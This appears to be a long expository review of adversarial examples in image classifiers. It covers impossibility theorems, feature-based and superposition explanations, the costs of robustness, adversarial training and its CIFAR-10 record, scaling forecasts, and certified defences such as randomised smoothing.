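Suppose a classifier gets 1 percent of the inner sphere wrong. By a theorem called the isoperimetric inequality, the errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single round cap, say at the north pole. On a globe, a cap with 1 percent of the surface reaches down to about latitude 79°, and the average point is about 79 degrees away from it. In 500 dimensions, so little of the surface is near the pole that the cap must reach down to about 6° to cover 1 percent. The average point is then only about 6 degrees from an error, a distance of roughly 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are about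 1.41 apart.

For an error rate $\mu$ in $n$ dimensions, the greatest possible average distance to the nearest error is approximately

$$d_{\max} \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the average beyond which a share $\mu$ of a bell curve lies. It is 2.33 for an error rate of 1 percent and 4.75 for one in a million. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold therefore only doubles the distance, from 0.10 to 0.21.

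Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million more. A gradient search that stayed on the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. When they repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found none.

The theorem ties adversarial examples to ordinary errors, so it does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors on the spheres. For example, a simpler network suited to the task learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited data. With only a million examples, it learned a badly warped boundary, although it made no errors on 20 million random test points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that should be nearly perfect after a modest amount of training data. In high dimensions, two points on the inner sphere are almost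 always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. Linking all points closer together than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore connects the inner sphere and leaves the outer points isolated.

Robustness also has more room to improve on real images than on the spheres. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 percent of the digits but is, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network they trained misclassified 0.7 percent of digits, and its errors were only 1.3 away on average. Robustness on MNIST could therefore improve about fivefold before the geometry required fewer ordinary errors.

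### What the impossibility theorems assume

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved the argument closer to images. They treated an image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, each running from 0 to 1. Take any class of images to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Then the share of that class that either gets a wrong label already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ is at least

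$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The quantity $U$ measures how concentrated the class is. It is the class's highest density, relative to images spread evenly over the whole cube.

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose there are two classes and each fills half of the cube evenly, so that $U = 2$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives at least 99.94 percent for any classifier. Two random points in this cube are about 22.6 apart, so a distance of 1 is very short. Spread evenly over all the values, it changes each one by 0.018, or fewer than five of the 256 brightness levels in a standard image file.

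But nearly every point in such a cube looks like television static. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so real classes occupy a tiny part of the cube and $U$ is enormous. A class spread evenly over half of each value's range has a $U$ of $2^{3072}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ passes 18, which is most of the distance between two random images. The theorem still holds for such a class, but it is too weak to be useful in practice. Nobody knows the value of $U$ for real photographs.

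The result has other limits. It is weak for the max norm, the measure that most tests use. It also assumes that the classifier gives every possible image a class label. A classifier that could answer "don't know" might escape the bound, although an attacker could then degrade its performance by altering images to get that answer. The theorem also concerns only whether adversarial examples exist, while an attacker has to find them.

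Shafahi and colleagues tested the common belief that more pixels make a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best possible classifier for the enlarged digits is exactly as robust as the best one for the originals if the perturbation budget scales with the image. Ordinary training still produced more fragile classifiers on the enlarged digits, so that weakness came from the training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, probably because they vary in many more ways. They concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's budget and how that budget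 is measured.

### Useful but fragile features

Another account puts the cause in the pictures themselves. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has done their worst:

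$$\text{useful: } \; \mathbb{E}\left[y \, f(x)\right] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; y \, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any feature that improves it. Some of these features are faint patterns that people cannot see and that a small perturbation can reverse. On this account, an attacker replaces the faint evidence for "dog" with faint evidence for "cat" and leaves the visible evidence unchanged.

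Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with a training set that looked mislabelled. For each training image, they picked a class at random, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. An image labelled "cat", for example, might still look like a dog to a person. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with their proper labels. It got 63.3 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a normally trained network.

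In a stricter version, all images in a class received the same wrong label, so that every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible features of these images would call ordinary dogs cats. The new network still classified 43.7 percent of ordinary images correctly, which it could only have learned to do from the perturbations. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was 87.9 percent in the first experiment and 64.4 percent in the stricter one.

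This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses the patterns in one will often work on the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the stricter set. The kinds that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

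It cannot be the whole explanation, however. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues also questioned how useful the faint patterns are. They extracted fragile and robust features from image collections and gave them to systems that learn without labels, for instance by removing noise from pictures. They scored each set of features by the accuracy it gave, as a percentage of the accuracy with complete images. On the Tiny-ImageNet collection, fragile features scored 65 percent when the network learned from labels, but only 14 percent in a noise-removing system. Robust features scored 88 and 86 percent respectively. They concluded that the fragile patterns are shortcuts that work for one style of training.

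Their finding doesn't help most of the classifiers that people attack, because those learn from labels. It does raise the hope that another style of training would avoid the shortcuts, but changing the style isn't enough by itself. When Li and colleagues trained label-free systems only on the supposedly robust features, AutoAttack still defeated most of them.

If Ilyas and colleagues are even partly right, a fragile network has learned what its training rewarded, and there is no fault for an engineer to find and remove. To make it robust, the designer has to change the training goal so that the network stops using some features that help it on ordinary images.

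### More data or larger models

A robust classifier may exist but still be hard to learn from the available examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this happens in a simple setting where each class is a round cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

Suppose every example consists of 10,000 measurements. In one class, each measurement averages either +1 or −1, following a fixed pattern, and in the other class the signs are reversed. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 hides the pattern in any single measurement. A learner uses the measurements from one labelled example as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new example of the same class, the weighted sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its sign is right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

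An attacker who may shift each measurement by 0.5 can move the sum by 0.5 times the total size of the weights, as in the bus example. When the learner has a single training example, most of each weight is noise, which makes the weights about four times as large as the pattern alone would. The attack then moves the sum by about 20,000 and almost always causes a misclassification. If the learner averages 25 examples, the noise falls by a factor of five, so the attack moves the sum by only about 5,800 and rarely succeeds.

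In the general result, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy in $d$ dimensions, but the number needed for robustness against a fixed max-norm budget grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. This lower limit applies to every possible learning method.

Schmidt and colleagues saw signs of the same shortage in practice. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all the attacked training images correctly, but it got only 47 percent of unseen attacked images right. On MNIST the gap between training and test images was small. To explain the difference, they studied a second setting in which every measurement is exactly +1 or −1. In that setting, a classifier can round each measurement to the nearer value, which erases any small perturbation, and one example is again enough. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and adding a rounding step did make MNIST networks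 much more robust. The amount of extra data needed for robustness therefore depends on the kind of data, and no formula gives it for photographs.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a price in model size. They measured fragility by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio between a change in a model's output and the change in the input that caused it. A small $L$ means that small perturbations have small effects. For a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, they proved that, apart from constants and logarithms,

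$$L \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof uses the same concentration that makes the spheres difficult. On data of this kind, a smooth function's output hardly varies from one random input to the next, so the chance that any one smooth function fits the random part of $n$ labels is tiny, at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions. For at least one of them to fit, $p$ must be about as large as $nd/L^2$, which rearranges into the formula.

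About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples of dimension $d$, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. Bubeck and Sellke used this to estimate the size of a robust model for ImageNet, in a calculation they call "highly speculative". They assumed that the photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, and arrived at 10 to 100 billion parameters. Researchers were then training networks with 100 million to 1 billion parameters to be robust on ImageNet.

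The estimate assumes that real data concentrates as points on a sphere do. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and proves only that $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{n/p}$. Without the assumption, about as many parameters as examples might be enough for a smooth model. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later work that extends the original law to common classification losses, which makes it more relevant to practice but does not settle whether photographs fit the assumption. Size is also only a necessary condition in these theorems, so a model large enough to be smooth can still be fragile after training.

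### Does robustness cost accuracy?

A network that stops using fragile features loses the accuracy they provided. Suppose that one feature, which the attacker cannot alter, indicates the right class 90 percent of the time. Another 400 features are fragile. Each averages +0.15 for one class and −0.15 for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, so any one of them is nearly useless alone. Their sum averages 60 for the first class with a standard deviation of 20, so its sign is right 99.9 percent of the time.

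If the attacker can shift each faint feature by 0.3, the average moves from 60 to −60 and the sum is wrong 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier that uses the faint features is therefore almost perfect without an attacker but almost always wrong against one, while a classifier that uses only the sturdy feature is right 90 percent of the time in both cases. On these data, no classifier can be both almost perfect without an attacker and 90 percent accurate against one.

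Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the two goals can conflict, and Ilyas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for classes with bell-shaped distributions. But they also describe a very similar task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Standard training on that task finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds the perfect one. The trade-off therefore depends on the data, as does the number of extra training examples needed for robustness.

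Evidence from real images does not settle the question. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment classified about 87 percent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 95.3 percent for Ilyas and colleagues' normally trained one. But the two networks differed in other ways too, and the gap might shrink with more training data. A gap between current methods also does not show that every possible method would have one.

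### Features that share space

Two recent papers look for the cause inside the network. Each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. Many researchers believe that a network represents a concept, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of these activations. If two directions are at right angles, a change in one concept doesn't affect the reading of the other. But a layer with 512 activations can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, and the standard network ResNet-18 has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet labels from 512 activations. Networks represent the extra concepts by using directions that aren't quite at right angles, which is called superposition.

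If $a_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, the network's reading for concept $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other concepts. An ordinary image contains few concepts at once, so the interference stays small. But suppose 100 concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. An attacker who raises all of them by 0.05 adds $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ to the reading for "cat" without adding anything that looks like a cat.

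Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained very small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how many features were present at once, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so the causal effect ran in both directions.

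They could not control superposition in a full-sized network, so they looked for indirect signs of it using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few separate features. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 than on the standard one, as expected if the adversarially trained versions had less superposition. In the last group of layers, images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images.

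Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a small linear network from the angles between its directions. Projected gradient descent found almost the same perturbations. When they gave the network as many dimensions as it had classes, the directions settled at right angles and all 1,000 attacks failed. They also explained why attacks transfer between networks in this setting. Only 5 percent transferred when the training data left two networks free to arrange their directions differently, compared with 98 percent when correlations in the data forced both into the same arrangement.

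The evidence is less clear for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common modern design, on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between directions predicted the pattern of successful attacks well (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. The interference may have moved to earlier layers, which they did not measure in the same way, or the attacks may have had another cause. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

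If superposition is the main cause, robustness would involve a trade-off that better training could not remove. Superposition lets a network represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so a robust network would have to represent fewer concepts or be much larger. Bubeck and Sellke's law also suggests that robustness requires larger networks.

### Exponential misalignment

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli measured the dimension of the set of images that a network accepts as examples of a given class. Earlier geometric work had considered the dimension of the space of all images, or of the data.

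For a class such as "cat", this set contains every possible image that the network considers at least 90 percent likely to be a cat. They call it the network's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", stopping once it passes 90 percent. They repeat this for up to a million random starting images and estimate how many independent directions the resulting images vary in.

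Their main estimate is the participation ratio. It uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of the samples along $D$ perpendicular directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is about 1.4, because one direction accounts for most of the variance. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, but it gives only a lower limit when the dimension is high.

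A standard CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.78 percent of ordinary images correctly, but none of the attacked ones, had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for each class. Real photographs of a class had a ratio of about 10. On ImageNet, a standard network's ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network accepts exponentially more images as cats than people would, which is the "exponential misalignment" of the paper's title. Nearly all of these images look like noise.

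The same was true of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that scores how well a picture matches any text. The ratio was over 135,000 for the text "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a meaningless string of letters.

High dimension could explain fragility because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every point. If the images a network labels "cat" formed such a set, a photograph of a dog would always have one nearby. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a filled ellipsoid of dimension $d$ in a space of $D$ dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about $(D-d)/6$, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. In simulations for the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extended in every direction.

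The researchers tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. As predicted, the more robust networks had perceptual manifolds that were lower in dimension and further from random images. Several robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of photographs, and only samples from their lowest-dimensional classes began to look right. In one network with 71 percent robust accuracy, recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared in classes with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43 percent robust accuracy had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its samples still looked like noise.

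This pattern does not show that high dimension causes fragility. Each sample starts as noise and stops at the edge of the set. If the edge is close, the sample is still mostly noise, and pure noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects the distance from the starting noise to the set, which is nearly the same thing as robustness. The 90 percent confidence threshold may also matter, because it is much stricter for robust networks. Standard networks are often at least 95 percent confident about ordinary images, whereas robust networks are only 60 to 70 percent confident about those they classify correctly.

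The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human figure comes from photographs alone. A person would still recognise a cat in a photograph with a little noise added in any direction, so the set of images that people accept must be larger than the set of natural photographs. Salvatore and colleagues have shown that networks confidently accept a vast range of images that no person would, and that robust networks accept a narrower range. Testing the causal claim would require training networks specifically to lower the dimension and seeing whether they became robust, and none of the 18 networks had been trained that way.

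### The comparison with human vision

Human vision is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the theorems. The limits that Gilmer and Shafahi proved apply to any classifier, including human vision. If photographs met the theorems' assumptions closely enough for those limits to matter at the usual perturbation sizes, tiny changes would make people mistake most dogs for cats. But people normally see nothing wrong with adversarial images, so a visual system can be both accurate and far more robust than today's networks.

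Nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain, so the images found not to affect people were made to fool networks, and Salvatore and colleagues claim no more than that. A perturbation designed for a particular person might affect them more. Some perturbations designed for networks do have a small effect on people. Elsayed and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), whose participants saw each picture only briefly, and Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also found that subtle perturbations could slightly sway people's judgements. Human vision seems to share some of the networks' sensitivities, but to a much smaller degree.

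## How much have defenders gained?

Most published defences added little or no protection, but a few have held up, and adversarial training has gained the most. In 2018, the best-known network trained this way correctly labelled 44 percent of attacked photographs on the standard CIFAR-10 test. By 2024, the best network reached 74 percent. Certified defences offer a proof instead of a test result, but they usually cover only small perturbations or greatly reduce accuracy. The commercial models that read images in 2026 are still vulnerable to a kind of attack that researchers proposed in 2016.

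### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training searches for parameters $\theta$ that keep the average loss on the training images low. Mądry and colleagues asked for more. They wanted the loss to stay low even after an attacker has made the worst change to each image that the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

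The inner maximum is the attacker's task, and the outer minimum is the defender's. If a defender could bring the whole expression close to zero, hardly any perturbation within the budget would fool the network, whatever search method the attacker used. In practice, the defender can only approximate the inner maximum, using projected gradient descent.

The training loop has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
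2. Attack each image, starting from a random point within the budget and taking several steps of projected gradient descent against the network as it currently stands.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the parameters, and adjust the parameters to lower that loss.
4. Move to the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the network has changed.

The third step treats each perturbation as fixed, although a slightly different network would have a slightly different worst case. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Training a neural network meets neither condition, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in Mądry's experiments.

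Generating attacks during training takes a lot of computation. Mądry's group used seven attack steps on CIFAR-10, so each update took eight gradient computations instead of the one needed in ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the total training time at 3 to 30 times that of an ordinary network.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Mądry's network classified 89.3 percent of digits correctly under the strongest attack the group tried. On CIFAR-10, the budget was 8/255, which lets each pixel value move by up to 8 of its 256 levels, and the network classified 45.8 percent of photographs correctly under attack. It got 87.3 percent of unaltered photographs right, compared with 95.2 percent for the same design with ordinary training.

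Two of the group's failures show that the method needs a strong attack and a large enough network. When they trained against the one-step fast gradient sign method with a large budget, the networks learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations that this attack produces, and projected gradient descent still fooled them. When they trained very small networks against projected gradient descent, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify unaltered images. A robust network has to give one label to a whole box of images around each training example, so the boundary between classes has to bend around all those boxes. A small network can't represent such a complicated shape.

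### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. It generally accepts only defences with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation while the network is running (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*). Defences that break these rules often just mask the gradient.

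The table shows the main advances on CIFAR-10. All use a budget of 8/255 except the one in the second row, which uses a very slightly smaller budget.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | Training against projected gradient descent |
| 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | A loss that balances ordinary and attacked images |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Extra photographs without labels |
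| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | A larger network, also with extra photographs |
| 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic images from a better generator |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images and a better-chosen network size |

The best robust network now gets 26 percent of attacked images wrong, down from 56 percent. Accuracy on unattacked images has also risen, to within about a percentage point of the ordinary network that the leaderboard lists for comparison. But the best ordinary networks now get nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph right, so robust networks are still somewhat less accurate on unattacked images.

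More data made the biggest difference, as Schmidt and colleagues' theory suggests. In 2020, one large network design reached 57.14 percent robust accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87 percent with additional photographs. Researchers then turned to image generators, which can produce as many new examples as researchers have the computing power to use. The quality of these images seems to matter as well as their number. The same design reached 66.10 percent in 2021 with 100 million synthetic images, and 70.69 percent in 2023 with 50 million from a better generator.

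Progress has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by nearly 22 points between the 2018 entry and October 2020, and by fewer than 8 points over the next four years. In April 2026 the 2024 network was still first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports 74.97 percent for a different type of network, also trained on synthetic images, but the leaderboard did not include it.

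One apparent record shows why the leaderboard accepts attacks other than AutoAttack. In 2024 a group added a filtering step called MeanSparse to the top network, and its score under AutoAttack rose from 73.71 to 75.28 percent. An attack adapted to the filter lowered the score to 73.10 percent, slightly below the unmodified network's.

CIFAR-10 is also an easy test, with only ten labels. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size but a hundred labels. The best RobustBench entry for CIFAR-100 correctly classifies 75.22 percent of ordinary images and 42.66 percent of attacked ones. It comes from the same 2023 work that reached 70.69 percent on CIFAR-10.

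### Could scale finish the job?

The network at the top of the CIFAR-10 table came out of an attempt to predict how far more computing power could take adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. With images of perfect quality, their main formula is

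$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $L$ is a test loss that combines ordinary and attacked images, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third, $E$, is the loss that would remain with infinitely many parameters and training images. Lower-quality synthetic images increase the last two terms.

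The formula implied that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69 to 71.59 percent. When they increased the computation to more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, they reached 73.71 percent.

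The long-range forecast, however, was that robust accuracy would level off at about 90 percent, even with unlimited data and perfect synthetic images. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which the group equates to running 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time for 3,000 years.

To find out why accuracy under attack should have a ceiling, the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. If the people and GPT-4 would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, the people's average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46 percent, almost exactly the predicted ceiling, and GPT-4's would be 85.31 percent.

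Many of the images no longer showed the labelled object. The group judged 727 of them invalid because too few of the four people had recognised the object to rule out lucky guesses. In 39 percent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, since the picture now seemed to show something else, such as a different animal. Faint static is enough to fool a fragile network, but a robust network resists it, so a successful attack often has to make the image look like another object, which can fool people too.

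The right target for this test is therefore probably closer to 90 percent than 100. The network is still about 17 points behind the people. Removing the invalid images hardly changes the gap, with the network scoring 79.49 percent and the people 96.46.

These estimates are rough. The human result comes from only three researchers, who knew the purpose of the study, and some of the images were hard to recognise even before the attack. The forecast extends to about a billion times the computing power of the largest training run, so its agreement with the human result could be partly luck. It also covers only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could change the curve.

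Two years later, there was little sign of such a method. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues judged that networks were still "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

### Larger photographs

On ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied, the usual budget is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10. Researchers had long concentrated on small networks for ImageNet because adversarial training took so much computation. Singh, Croce and Hein showed in 2023 that newer network designs brought large gains. They also replaced the first stage of these designs, which cuts the image into patches, with a few layers of convolution, which scan it in small overlapping windows. This made the networks more robust to kinds of perturbation not used in training.

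The largest adversarially trained network had about 200 million parameters until Wang and colleagues trained one with a billion, using more than a billion captioned images from the web. It reached 71.0 percent robust accuracy on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous record.

They could do this because they reduced the computation needed for most of the training. In a long first stage, they trained the network on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the usual number of pixels, and used only a one-step attack. A short second stage used full-sized images and a three-step attack. In a trial with a smaller network, shrinking the images saved three quarters of the computation and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5 to 52.5 percent. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was 39.3 percent.

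Training on the one-step attack alone had failed in Mądry's experiments, but it worked well as preparation for training on a stronger attack. Bartoldson's group expected little gain from further scaling on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet networks had started with much more room to improve.

### Proofs in place of tests

Almost every robust accuracy on the leaderboard is an upper limit, because someone may find a better attack. A certified defence also provides a lower limit. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has one such network, from 2020. It is proven to classify 32.24 percent of the test images correctly under every perturbation within the budget, and it classified 32.64 percent correctly under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between those two numbers, so a better attack could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73 percent of ordinary photographs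 correctly, about half as many as the best adversarially trained networks.

Defenders can get a proof of this kind by tracking the range of values that each part of the network could take. Suppose one unit computes $2a - 3b$, where $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.2 and an attacker may change each by up to 0.03. The unit normally outputs 0.4, and the attacker can only move that output between 0.25 and 0.55. The defender calculates such ranges for every layer in turn. If the lowest possible score for the right label is still above the highest possible score for any other, no attack within the budget can succeed.

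The ranges tend to widen at each layer because the method allows for combinations of worst cases that could never happen together, so the network has to be trained specifically to keep the ranges narrow. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position*, a critical assessment of certified defences, that the method needs too much time and memory to be used on complex networks and large images.

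Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed its best-known form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, runs them all through the network and outputs the most common label. From the votes, the defender computes a radius:

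$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

Here $p_1$ is a cautious low estimate of the winning label's share of the votes, and $p_2$ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. As before, $\Phi^{-1}$ turns shares into standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 10 percent becomes −1.28. No perturbation with Euclidean length below $r$ can change the winning label.

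Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5, the winner has at least 90 percent of the votes and the runner-up has at most 10 percent. The radius is then $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$.

The guarantee holds because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when the shift is small compared with $\sigma$. Votes can change only where the clouds differ. In the example, a shift of 0.3 could reduce the winner's share from 90 percent to 75 percent at worst. A shift of 0.64 could reduce it to 50 percent, where the winner might lose.

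A radius of 0.64 is not very large. The leaderboard's budget allows all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 8/255, which adds up to a Euclidean length of 1.74. For the radius to reach 1.74 with the same noise, the winning label would need about 99.975 percent of the votes.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If 1,000 copies all agree, the defender can be 99.9 percent confident only that the true share is above 99.3 percent, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.91, but the defender has to run the network 100,000 times per picture. More noise would enlarge the radius for the same vote, but it would also make a clear vote less likely, because noise with a standard deviation of half the full brightness range already hides much of the picture.

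### Why a certificate does not amount to security

Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics of certified defences but object to how people may interpret a certificate, which they warn could provide "security theater".

A certificate guarantees that nearby inputs get the same label, but that label can be wrong. For example, a classifier could ignore its input and always give 75 percent of its votes to "cat". With the noise level used above, every image would get a certificate with a radius of about 0.34, including images of dogs.

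An adversarial example can also have a certificate. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that it falls well inside the region a network labels "cat", the certificate measures how far the altered image is from losing that wrong label. In academic tests, researchers know the right labels and count only certified labels that are correct, but someone deploying the network doesn't know the right label for a new image.

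A certificate can still help a deployer who knows how far an attacker could have moved the image. If that distance is smaller than the certified radius, the model must have given the original image the same label, so the attack didn't change the result. Cullen and colleagues concede this. But the limit on the attacker must hold in the real world, and an attacker has no reason to respect one chosen by a researcher.

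The attacker may also measure distance differently. Cullen and colleagues give a formula for translating a certificate from one norm to another. For a Euclidean radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions, the guarantee against an attacker who may change every value by the same amount extends only to

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, the radius of 0.64 becomes 0.012, or about three brightness levels per value. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it becomes 0.0017, less than half a level. A certificate that seems strong in one norm can therefore be nearly useless in another, and the problem is worse for larger images.

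Certificates could help an attacker. Anyone who can see the certified radius knows that no adversarial examples lie within it and can search further out. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people the deployer trusts.

Cullen and colleagues agree in principle that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they fear that a deployer who hears the word "guaranteed" will neglect other protections. They offer no evidence that this happens, and they describe the technology as still far from practical use, so this prediction is weaker than their technical points. A certificate permanently settles a narrow question, which no test can do, but the question is often narrower than the certificate's name implies.

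### Attacks outside the budget

Adversarial training is similarly narrow. A network learns to resist the perturbations it trains on, but a real attacker may use others. On MNIST, the accuracy of Mądry's network dropped sharply once the perturbation budget slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

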